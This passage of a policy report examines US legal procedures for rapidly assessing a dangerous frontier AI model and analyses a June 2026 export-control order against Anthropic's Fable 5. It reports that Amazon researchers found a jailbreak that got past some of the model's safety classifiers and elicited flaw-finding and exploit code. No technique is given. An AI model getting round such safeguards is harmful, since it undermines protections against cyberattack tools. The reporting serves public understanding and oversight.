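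As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but most of its powers expire on 11 December. The stopgap law moved that date from 30 September, and a further extension would most likely come in the next stopgap. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025, during the shutdown.

Some powers would survive a lapse of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including section 708, on agreements among companies. Section 705, on compulsory surveys, and section 710, on unpaid experts, are not on the list. Section 705 says the President may use its powers for two years after the Act ends, so the government could argue that they would also survive. A developer's lawyers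 would reply that section 705 had expired.

A bill to extend the Act to September 2031 passed the House Financial Services Committee 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. Meanwhile, the administration has used the Act freely. In October, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported that the President had determined that energy production shortfalls threatened national defence.

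A declared national emergency does affect one part of the Act, Title III, which lets the government buy from companies, lend to them or subsidise them to expand production of essential goods. Projects above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, but the President can waive this requirement during a national emergency, as President Trump did for energy projects in April 2026. Title III money is meant for expanding supply, so it could not easily pay for testing a model.

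Title I might be more useful because it lets the government require a company to fill a federal contract before its other orders. That could get CAISSI computing time from a cloud provider with none to spare, if the centre could pay. The President can currently use Title I without declaring an emergency, but the House bill would limit it to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

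### Compulsory surveys

Under section 705, the President may demand any information needed to administer the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this power for its January 2024 survey of AI developers. In November 2026, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in the defence industry, according to Newsroom America.

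Section 705 does not lift the PRA, but it solves two problems that emergency processing leaves open. First, it requires developers to answer. If the questionnaire were voluntary, a rival that had found the same hacking ability in its own model might prefer not to mention it. Second, it requires the government to keep the answers confidential in most cases, which gives officials the legal authority to promise confidentiality.

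The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which a large AI developer would hardly notice, and the House bill would raise it only to $100,000. An individual who wilfully refuses can also face up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order an answer. Prison and a court order are probably more persuasive than the fine, but a court fight could outlast the month.

The timetable depends on which PRA route the bureau chooses. It must first define the survey's purpose and check that no other agency already has the information, which might take two days if officials hurry. If it then sent the questions to OIRA on day 3 under its standing generic clearance, approval would take about ten business days, until around day 17, and answers on a ten-day deadline would arrive around day 27. Emergency processing could bring the answers in by about day 15, but because these answers would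 be compulsory, the department would have to justify a deadline shorter than 30 days.

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* also exempts rules issued under the Act from the general statute on rulemaking, though they still normally need 30 days of public comment. An official who finds "urgent and compelling circumstances" may issue a temporary rule first and take comments before making it final. The department could use this to require all developers above a certain size to report dangerous AI abilities as they find them. The department would still need PRA approval for the reports, and OMB might hesitate to approve such a rule in a week.

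A survey's purpose also raises a legal question, because Congress gave the President this power to administer the DPA, which is mostly about whether industry can supply what the country needs. Critics of the January 2024 survey thought asking about safety tests stretched the Act. Officials would have a stronger legal case if they asked what the models could do to critical infrastructure and what the developers could supply to defend it.

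### Agreements among companies

If several developers' models had the same dangerous ability, officials might want the developers to compare test results or delay their releases together. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, but Section 708 gives them a defence if they act under a government-approved agreement. FACA does not apply to the consultations that produce the agreement or to work done under it.

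The exemption covers only consultations aimed at reaching an agreement, so officials could not use it just to get six experts' opinion of a model. FEMA's general rule on these agreements, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires any advisory committee created to support an agreement to comply with FACA.

The process begins when the President finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". President Trump made a finding in these words on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to the Defense Secretary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The memorandum concerned munitions and supply chains, so an AI agreement would probably need a new finding.

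The later steps take longer. The Energy Department's 2025 rule for agreements with nuclear companies, in the eCFR's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), sets them out:

1. A Senate-confirmed official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before talking to companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval.
2. The department sends the Attorney General a written proposal that names the participants and the threat.
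3. The department publishes notice of each meeting at least seven days ahead. Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission officials attend, and the department keeps a verbatim transcript.
4. The Secretary certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would work, and publishes the finding.

The Energy Department's rule has no emergency exception to either of its waiting periods. An AI agreement would follow a different rule, but the waiting periods would be similar. If the President signed the finding on day 2 and the Commerce Department consulted the Attorney General the next day, the department could talk to developers from day 13, a Saturday. If approval came on Monday, day 15, and a notice appeared in the Federal Register on day 18, the first meeting could take place on day 25. The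 developers would then have less than a week to negotiate terms that would probably affect billions of dollars in sales.

The process took far longer during the pandemic. President Trump delegated the power for COVID-19 on 27 March 2020. FEMA completed an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies on 17 August, 143 days later, according to a FEMA notice. Before companies could coordinate on masks and gloves under the agreement, FEMA also had to activate a plan for protective equipment. It did not announce that activation until a notice of 8 December.

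Once an agreement exists, it suits secret work much better than a FACA committee does. Under the Energy Department's rule, officials may close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, and may publish the notice up to ten days after the meeting, so a hacking group reading the Federal Register would learn of the discussion only afterwards. FEMA did this in 2020, announcing on 31 December a meeting held on 21 December. A single company can also meet officials to exchange information without these procedures, as long as the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission promptly get a copy.

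Developers already have a narrower protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange technical details of threats and software flaws without breaking antitrust law. The act does not cover an agreement to delay a model, and GovCon Wire reports that it too runs only until 11 December.

### Unpaid experts and the executive reserve

Section 710 lets the President employ people "of outstanding experience and ability" without pay. Most must be advisers, but an expert may fill another kind of post if it requires skills that the government cannot get from a full-time salaried employee. Unlike an ordinary consultant, the engineer from Developer A could arguably run the tests, with a salaried official making any policy decisions.

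The U.S. Code requires the agency head to certify four things in writing, including that the appointment is necessary to carry out the DPA and that the agency could not find a qualified full-time employee. The agency must also publish the engineer's name and private employer in the Federal Register, and the engineer must file a financial disclosure report. An agency that had already looked for candidates could do all this in about a week. Showing that the work carries out the DPA would be harder, unless the tests were part of a section 705 survey or a section 708 agreement.

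Section 710 once exempted these appointees from several conflict-of-interest laws. Congress removed the exemptions in 2009, though older accounts of the Act may still mention them. An engineer with $2 million in Developer A's shares would therefore need the same written waiver as any other federal employee before testing Developer B's model.

The section also provides for an executive reserve, a group of people from outside government who train in peacetime and take up government posts when the President determines that there is a "national defense emergency". Congress removed the reserve's conflict-of-interest exemption in 2009 as well. The reserve has been largely dormant for years, so if the President made that determination on the day of the call, officials would have nobody to summon. The House bill would reorganise the reserve around volunteers with "unique expertise".

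### What works before any harm

In the example, officials have a warning but no attack, so they could not use the cyber fund, at least until someone steals the model or uses it. The public health waiver would not help with a hacking ability. Both were designed for events that have begun or are about to begin. If officials waited for either trigger, the assessment would lose much of its value before they got the power.

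The section 705 survey is the strongest option because the government can use it when it needs information, even if no harm has occurred. With emergency processing, the government could use it to compel answers from all 12 developers by the middle of the month. A Title I order for computing time would not require an incident either. Section 710 might let the engineer do more useful work, but someone would have to deal with the shares first.

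A section 708 agreement is also legally available before any harm occurs, because the President need only find that conditions "may" pose a threat. It would come too late for the 30-day assessment, but it could be useful in the second month if the assessment showed that several companies should hold back their models.

The Stafford Act is the hardest to judge. Its wording covers threats that have not yet materialised, and the President could free $5 million by signing a declaration. But declaring an emergency over an unreleased model would reveal the danger to the public and to foreign governments before officials knew how serious it was. A President who needed only $5 million would probably ask the Pentagon to find it instead.

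## What happened when the government acted against a frontier model in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and within hours the company withdrew both for everyone. Officials had learned of the flaw that prompted the order only the day before. None of the five rules delayed the order, because officials sent out no questionnaire, set up no committee and apparently spent no new money. Most of the known technical work on the danger was done after the order, in the 18 days before the department lifted it.

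### From the warning to the shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using the model's hacking ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it to find flaws in their own software.

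Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of those safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. The companies' names are not public.

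Accounts of Friday's events conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further detail. President Trump reportedly approved the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

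Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

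### How access returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. On Monday 15 June they met officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, at the Commerce Department. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the two sides were meeting almost every day. But by Tuesday they had reached an impasse.

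The government made its first concession on Friday 26 June, two weeks after the order, when Lutnick exempted more than 100 US companies and government agencies. They could now use Mythos 5, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases Anthropic's powerful model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On the same day, at the government's request but without a formal order, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

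Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. He set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

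### A letter to one company

The department used an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally list the goods and technologies that need a licence. A Bureau of Industry and Security regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), also lets officials tell one company privately that a particular item needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that it will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

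The requirement takes effect at once. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the letter lets the bureau avoid the delay of publishing a draft rule and taking comments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026).

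The five rules hardly apply to this procedure. The PRA covers identical questions put to ten or more persons, not a notice telling one company that it needs a licence, and the bureau already has PRA approval for its licence application form. The companies that called officials gave their own views separately, so they were not an advisory committee. Amazon had financial interests on both sides, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also develops its own AI models, but Section 208 did not apply to its researchers because they were not federal employees. Ordinary staff budgets cover the work of writing a letter.

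Counting Thursday 11 June as day 1, Lutnick sent his letter on day 2. Gathering evidence under the rules would have taken much longer. On the fastest schedules in the 30-day example, an emergency request under the PRA would not have reached OMB by day 2. A chartered committee could have met around day 10, an outsider with an interim clearance could have seen secret data between days 13 and 18, and developers' answers would have arrived around day 15. The department lifted its last controls on day 20, so officials who had started all three steps on day 1 could have had the results before that final decision, but not before the first one.

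### Was the order legal?

Lutnick relied on the regulation and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section.

The main legal question is whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. When a customer in Canada types a question to Fable 5, the model's weights stay on servers Anthropic controls, and only the answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the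 bureau lacked the power to control it.

Rozenshtein finds the department's position more plausible than that. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But this reasoning covers only dangerous answers, while Lutnick restricted all foreign use. To justify a restriction that broad, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

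The choice of regulation is also odd. It covers military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national without explaining which intelligence uses the models made possible, as the Harvard Law Review observed. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the department some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

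The department may have been required to notify the public. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If that process applied, the department saved time by skipping a legally required step.

Anthropic was the company best placed to test these arguments in court, but it negotiated instead. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the talks, and Anthropic had little reason to wait for a judgment while its model was offline. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue, because it had employees in Canada who had lost access.

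### What officials knew

Officials had seen the model before its release. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable's safeguards. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release date several times and heard no objection. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

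The new evidence was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They reported no new flaws in real software. Moussouris, who has advised the government on export controls, said that officials had misread the report and that too few experts were advising them on how closely defensive work resembles attack.

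Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so a sceptic could repeat the test.

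It is much less clear what the government tested before it acted. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. S&P Global's account of the hearing gives no finding or date for a CAISI assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new safeguards did not exist until after the order, so at least part of that testing came after the order too.

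Officials have not said whether anyone in government reproduced Amazon's jailbreak before Friday evening, or whether they asked any independent expert about it. The other companies that called may have included rival developers, and nobody has said publicly what they reported. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, but the department has not published the comparison that the House members asked to receive by 26 June.

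### The dispute over the danger

The government's case did not depend only on the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 used the same underlying model. Only the safeguards kept the public from using its dangerous abilities, and one team had got past some of them within two days. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. White House officials called the controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause access.

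Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak is little evidence about the rest of the model. It screens requests with classifiers, which are small AI systems, and sets them to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's method got past only that margin, giving access to routine defensive work, and the filters on real attack tools still worked. It also warned that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

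Anthropic and the officials were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic measured what the jailbreak had produced, which other models could match, while officials seem to have worried about what the next jailbreak might produce. Neither Amazon's report nor Anthropic's comparison with other models could settle that. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. The officials' broader worry was reasonable, but they had known since the spring that safeguards would be the main protection, and had taken part in testing them.

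Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The review, the comparison with other models, the fix and CAISI's tests of it all happened within 18 days. This is the closest real example of a fast government assessment of a frontier model. It did not trigger the five rules because it involved only one company, whose own staff openly represented it and worked with people already in government.

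### The response to Mythos in the spring

The government had notice before the 11 June warning that AI models had become skilled at hacking. Anthropic had introduced the first Mythos model in April. It could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners and then, in consultation with security agencies, to about 40 more US companies.

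Relations worsened over who else should get it. Anthropic sent the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. That may explain how the department produced a letter within a day, and why Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence although the immediate complaint was a jailbreak.

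Meanwhile the White House was drafting an executive order on testing frontier models before release. Bessent, Cairncross, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the science adviser Michael Kratsios worked on it, and it had been under way for several weeks by late May, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). The White House invited company leaders to a signing on Thursday 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

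Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had phoned him that morning. Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan, but he now feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice.

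Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein had described the earlier plan as involving a 90-day review before release, three times as long as the signed order allows. The 12-day delay probably made little difference to the June case. If Trump had signed the same text on 21 May, its 60-day deadline for designing the review process would have fallen on 20 July, almost six weeks after Fable 5 came out on 9 June. But if the White House had issued the order soon after Mythos appeared in April, the process might have been ready, or nearly ready, when Fable 5 came out.

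On 26 May, 17 days before Lutnick sent his letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the government would respond to an AI cyber threat with whatever a White House under pressure could improvise.

### Would fewer rules have helped?

The record gives no sign that any of the five rules slowed the government in June. It also gives little sign that officials tried the kinds of inquiry that the rules would slow. They did not need a waiver or emergency approval to do several things that might have improved the decision:

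- CAISI could have run Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and other models. The PRA does not cover such tests. Anthropic said that it had made a similar comparison by Friday night.
- An official could have telephoned Moussouris, or someone like her, for an individual opinion. FACA would not have applied.
- The department could have given Anthropic its evidence in writing. The company said on the day of the order that it had received only a verbal account.

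The government had tested the model before release and Anthropic was answering its calls, so lack of access does not explain why this did not happen. A shortage of staff might be part of the reason. CAISI was small, and the bureau that issued the letter relied on it for technical judgments. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review every new model, noting that companies had recently released six in three months. But rerunning one set of prompts is a much smaller job, so a staff shortage can explain at most part of the haste on 12 June.

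The limits of the government's legal authority affected the form of its response more than the speed. No law lets officials simply pause a public AI model while they test it, so the department used a power designed for exports. That power restricts access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so a restriction on foreigners shut out Americans too. The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems. A narrower power might have paused Fable 5 alone. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they stay out of the voluntary review, so the administration seems to value the letter partly as a threat.

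Political choice probably mattered most. Officials decided to act on a day's warning and that the order could come before the evidence. Critics suspect a further motive, because the Pentagon had earlier blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. People on the government's side denied a connection, and a serious worry about hacking could have led to the same order. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

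Events that spring support the same conclusion about procedure. Anthropic says it began working with officials on the executive order about ten weeks before 30 June, or roughly 21 April, seven weeks before Fable 5 came out. In that time, officials could have obtained emergency approval for a questionnaire, set up an advisory committee at the ordinary pace, arranged interim clearances and completed the 30-day notice period for moving money. No published account mentions an attempt to do any of these.

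Politics and staffing may not be the only causes, because rules can affect decisions without appearing in any timeline. Officials who expect months of paperwork may never propose a survey or an expert panel. Mechanick has described this pattern, and the June order would fit it, but nobody has said publicly whether it happened here.

The case is also easier than the 30-day example in one respect, because officials were judging one company's model and the company had a strong reason to cooperate once its product was offline. To find out whether 11 rivals were close to the same ability, including in unreleased models, officials would have had to question the companies as well as test public models. The PRA would then have delayed them by at least several days.

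The role of outsiders remains unsettled. In a letter of 3 August, five senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking of frontier models, and under what legal authority (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked what opportunity a company would have to rebut the evidence against it in an emergency.

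## What could be arranged in advance to shorten the delays?

Officials could complete many of the slow steps in the 30-day example before any emergency. The Commerce Department could do much of this alone, for perhaps half a million dollars in the first year. The President could settle how the existing exceptions apply to AI. Only Congress could remove a statutory requirement or pay for a large standing group of experts.

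### What the Commerce Department could do alone

Preparing early helps with secrecy as well as speed. Several steps require a notice in the Federal Register, which could alert foreign hacking groups during an emergency. If published before an emergency, the same notice would reveal only that the department wants to be able to ask about hacking ability.

| Step | Cost in advance | Effect in the 30-day example | Weak point |
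|---|---|---|---|
| Get OMB approval for a set of AI questions | Staff work over six to nine months | Questions go out on day 1 instead of day 5 at best | The questions may be out of date |
| Charter a committee with a standing subcommittee | About $390,000 a year, the 2019 average | Joint advice by about day 11 instead of day 29 | The parent committee still needs seven days' notice |
| Appoint and clear experts | At least $5,000 for each Top Secret clearance | Access to secrets on day 1 instead of days 13 to 18 | Non-citizens can't get clearances |
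| Draft conflict-of-interest waivers | A few weeks of lawyers' time | An engineer starts in the first week instead of the second | An official must still judge the facts at the time |
| Sign payment agreements with other agencies | A few weeks of staff time | Money within days instead of one to four weeks | The other agency must have money to spare |

The department should seek approval in advance for the specific questionnaire, because a generic clearance would still leave a review of about ten business days. Officials could then send the questions to all 12 developers on the Monday of the call and have answers by day 11. Before an emergency, the department could also justify a ten-day deadline and work out what confidentiality it can promise.

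Questions about AI go out of date quickly, since a hacking exercise that only the best models pass this year may be easy for all models next year. Mechanick notes that OIRA accepts non-substantive changes without public comment. Replacing one exercise with a harder one might qualify. Wholly new questions would need emergency processing, but officials could send the approved questions while they waited.

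Setting up the committee in advance would save the most time, about 18 days compared with the ordinary pace. The subcommittee could meet in private on day 2, and the parent committee could consider its findings a week or so later. The difficulty is choosing members before anyone knows which AI capability will cause the alarm, since six hacking specialists could say little about a pathogen. To cover this, the department could appoint about 20 people with different skills and call on those it needed.

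The Institute for Law & AI recommends giving "zero-hour" appointments to the experts who would run tests. They would keep their ordinary jobs, and the government would pay them only when it called them in. The agency would obtain their clearances beforehand and could also issue their badges, computers and accounts, which normally takes a few weeks. Clearing all eight newcomers in the example to Top Secret would cost at least $40,000. The department would have to show a foreseeable need for each clearance, and a contractor's employee who goes more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance.

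Ethics lawyers could prepare model waivers for common situations, such as an engineer with unvested shares in a rival developer. The Institute also suggests information barriers that keep such a person away from certain documents and decisions. Candidates would at least learn from the models whether they had any chance of a waiver. But officials cannot complete a waiver in advance, because they must weigh the person's actual holding against the actual task, and a private company's shares may double in value in a year.

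The Commerce Department could also send Congress its 30-day notice before an emergency and set aside $5 million for urgent testing. NIST's main account keeps unspent money from year to year, so the reserve could stay there until needed. However, NIST would have to take the money from other work, and the appropriations committees might object to leaving a large sum unspent.

Agencies could also identify the AI security specialists they already have under contract, many of whom have clearances, and check whether those contracts let officials redirect them in a crisis. One expert told the Institute that such terms are common. Agencies could include them in future contracts, or sign a standing contract with several firms and place individual orders as needs arose. FEMA already signs contracts before disasters. A new standing contract takes months to set up, so there is good reason to start early.

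The easiest step is to inventory the government's own experts. The Institute wants each agency to report its AI security staff to OPM, with their skills and clearances, and thinks agencies could do this within months. On the Monday of the call, CAISSI could then find a cleared specialist at another agency without hiring anyone.

### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres to assess frontier models. Its candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they already know the agencies that run the classified review. Federal officials would still make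 the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, works in a similar way.

In the example, a centre could avoid several delays because many of its staff already have clearances, the agency would not have to hire them, and they would not need conflict-of-interest waivers. If the department had signed an order in advance, the centre could start testing in the first week.

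The Federation accepts that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres are already equipped for such work. In a 30-day assessment, the centre should work alongside CAISSI, because waiting for CAISSI to finish could take a week or more. Another weakness is that the centres would be independent of AI developers but not of the Defense Department, which funds them and contains the NSA. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might not see them as neutral.

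### What the President and OMB could settle

Officials could lose days arguing about whether an AI warning fits an exception that Congress or an agency wrote for other dangers. The White House could settle several of these arguments beforehand.

- OMB could tell agencies that a credible report of a dangerous new AI ability counts as an "unanticipated event" under the PRA's emergency rule, and promise a decision within two working days.
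- GSA could treat the same kind of report as an exceptional circumstance that justifies shorter notice for a new advisory committee.
- OPM could create a Schedule A category for AI security experts. The Institute expects this to be quicker than a new law, although OPM has little freedom over pay.
- The Justice Department could advise which of CAISSI's staff may keep working in a shutdown.
- The President could amend the order on classified information so that emergency disclosure clearly covers an urgent assessment, even before an attack.

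These steps mostly require lawyers' time, but some legal answers can take weeks. The Office of Legal Counsel took 43 days to write its Tech Force opinion. Each of the first four steps might save one to three days of argument in the example. Amending the order on classified information could save more, because an expert could read a document on the first day instead of waiting for an interim clearance.

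However, guidance cannot permit more than the statute does. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mechanick worries that even long-standing PRA practices, such as generic clearances, could now face serious legal challenges. The next President could also withdraw the guidance, and cautious agency lawyers might ignore it, as some did for years with OMB's memorandum on website testing.

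### A national AI reserve corps

The Institute for Law & AI's most ambitious proposal is a corps of outside specialists whom the government would choose, clear and train before a crisis. It is the only one of the Institute's recommendations that might be enough by itself. Members would come from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres.

The Institute doesn't set a headcount for the corps. If a third of the members were free at short notice, and half of those had no serious conflict of interest, the corps would need about 48 members to supply the eight people in the example. These fractions are guesses, but they show why a list of ten names would be too short. Top Secret clearances for 48 people would cost at least $240,000.

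Members would be special government employees, so their companies could keep paying them. They would have job protections like those of military reservists. The government would pay them only when it called them up, perhaps at ordinary federal rates. Congress could instead allow higher pay or a capped stipend.

Former officials told the Institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members have rarely worked together and may not know who is in charge. The Institute suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which members and agencies work through a simulated crisis and then review what went wrong. Agencies could hold the exercises alongside major AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

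The Institute considers four possible hosts:

- The White House has prestige and has run technology teams before. It lacks the staff to run a large programme, and a new administration could easily drop it.
- The Energy Department has a great deal of scientific expertise and long experience of working with universities and industry, but emergency response is not its main job.
- The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers and experience with temporary staff. Several researchers at frontier AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran, because of its reputation for bureaucracy and objections to some of its work.
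- NIST houses CAISSI, which understands the technology and the people, but the centre is small, already has many duties and has little experience of crises.

The Energy Department may be the best compromise. Its national laboratories have secure rooms and powerful computers, and many outside researchers already work with them. CAISI could still direct the testing.

In the example, corps members could start work on day 1 or 2, saving about ten days on hiring and up to two and a half weeks on clearances. A member from Developer A would still need a waiver to test Developer B's model. The corps would be hard to fill, since service pays little and employers may want their best people back during a crisis. The Institute suggests tax incentives or modest payments to employers, along with appeals to public service.

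OPM and a host agency could start a corps without new legislation, but the Institute prefers a law, partly because only Congress can relax the pay rules. It also wants Congress to provide dedicated funding.

### What only Congress could change

Congress could create a hiring power for AI emergencies. Such provisions often take only a sentence or two in the annual defence bill. In 2022, for example, Congress let the Secretary of State appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions. A similar provision for CAISSI could waive the usual hiring and pay rules, so officials would not have to work out which existing route fits. The Institute's second choice is to let companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which now excludes them. The Defense Department already has a similar exchange with industry, which Congress approved in the defence act for 2017. Either change might save a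 week or so in the example, but neither would remove the conflict of interest.

Mechanick proposes a broader rewrite of the PRA. He calculates that a single 30-day comment period would cut approval time by more than two thirds. Letting approvals last five years instead of three would reduce the number of reviews by 12 to 40 percent, giving OIRA's small staff more time for urgent requests.

Another of Mechanick's proposals would help more in the example, by letting OMB write rules that exempt whole categories of questions from public comment or from review. If one category covered urgent questions about dangerous AI abilities, officials could send all 12 developers a new questionnaire on day 1. He would also offer a fast track for studies that a recognised scientific body has approved, and remove the 180-day limit on approvals that skip public comment. But Congress must pass the law first,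 and OMB must then write the rule. A full exemption from review would also remove OIRA's check on duplicate questionnaires.

Congress has already exempted some programmes from PRA approval without tying the exemption to a declared emergency:

- The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts voluntary questions in research by the National Institutes of Health.
- The Affordable Care Act of 2010 exempts tests of new ways to pay for care under Medicare and Medicaid.
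- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 exempts a programme under which companies must report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

A similar one-sentence exemption could cover CAISI's voluntary questions to AI developers, saving about four days compared with a successful emergency request, and more if OMB was slow. But a compulsory programme can still be slow even with an exemption. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did not propose its reporting rule until April 2024, two years after the 2022 act, and it missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version.

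### The 2026 bills

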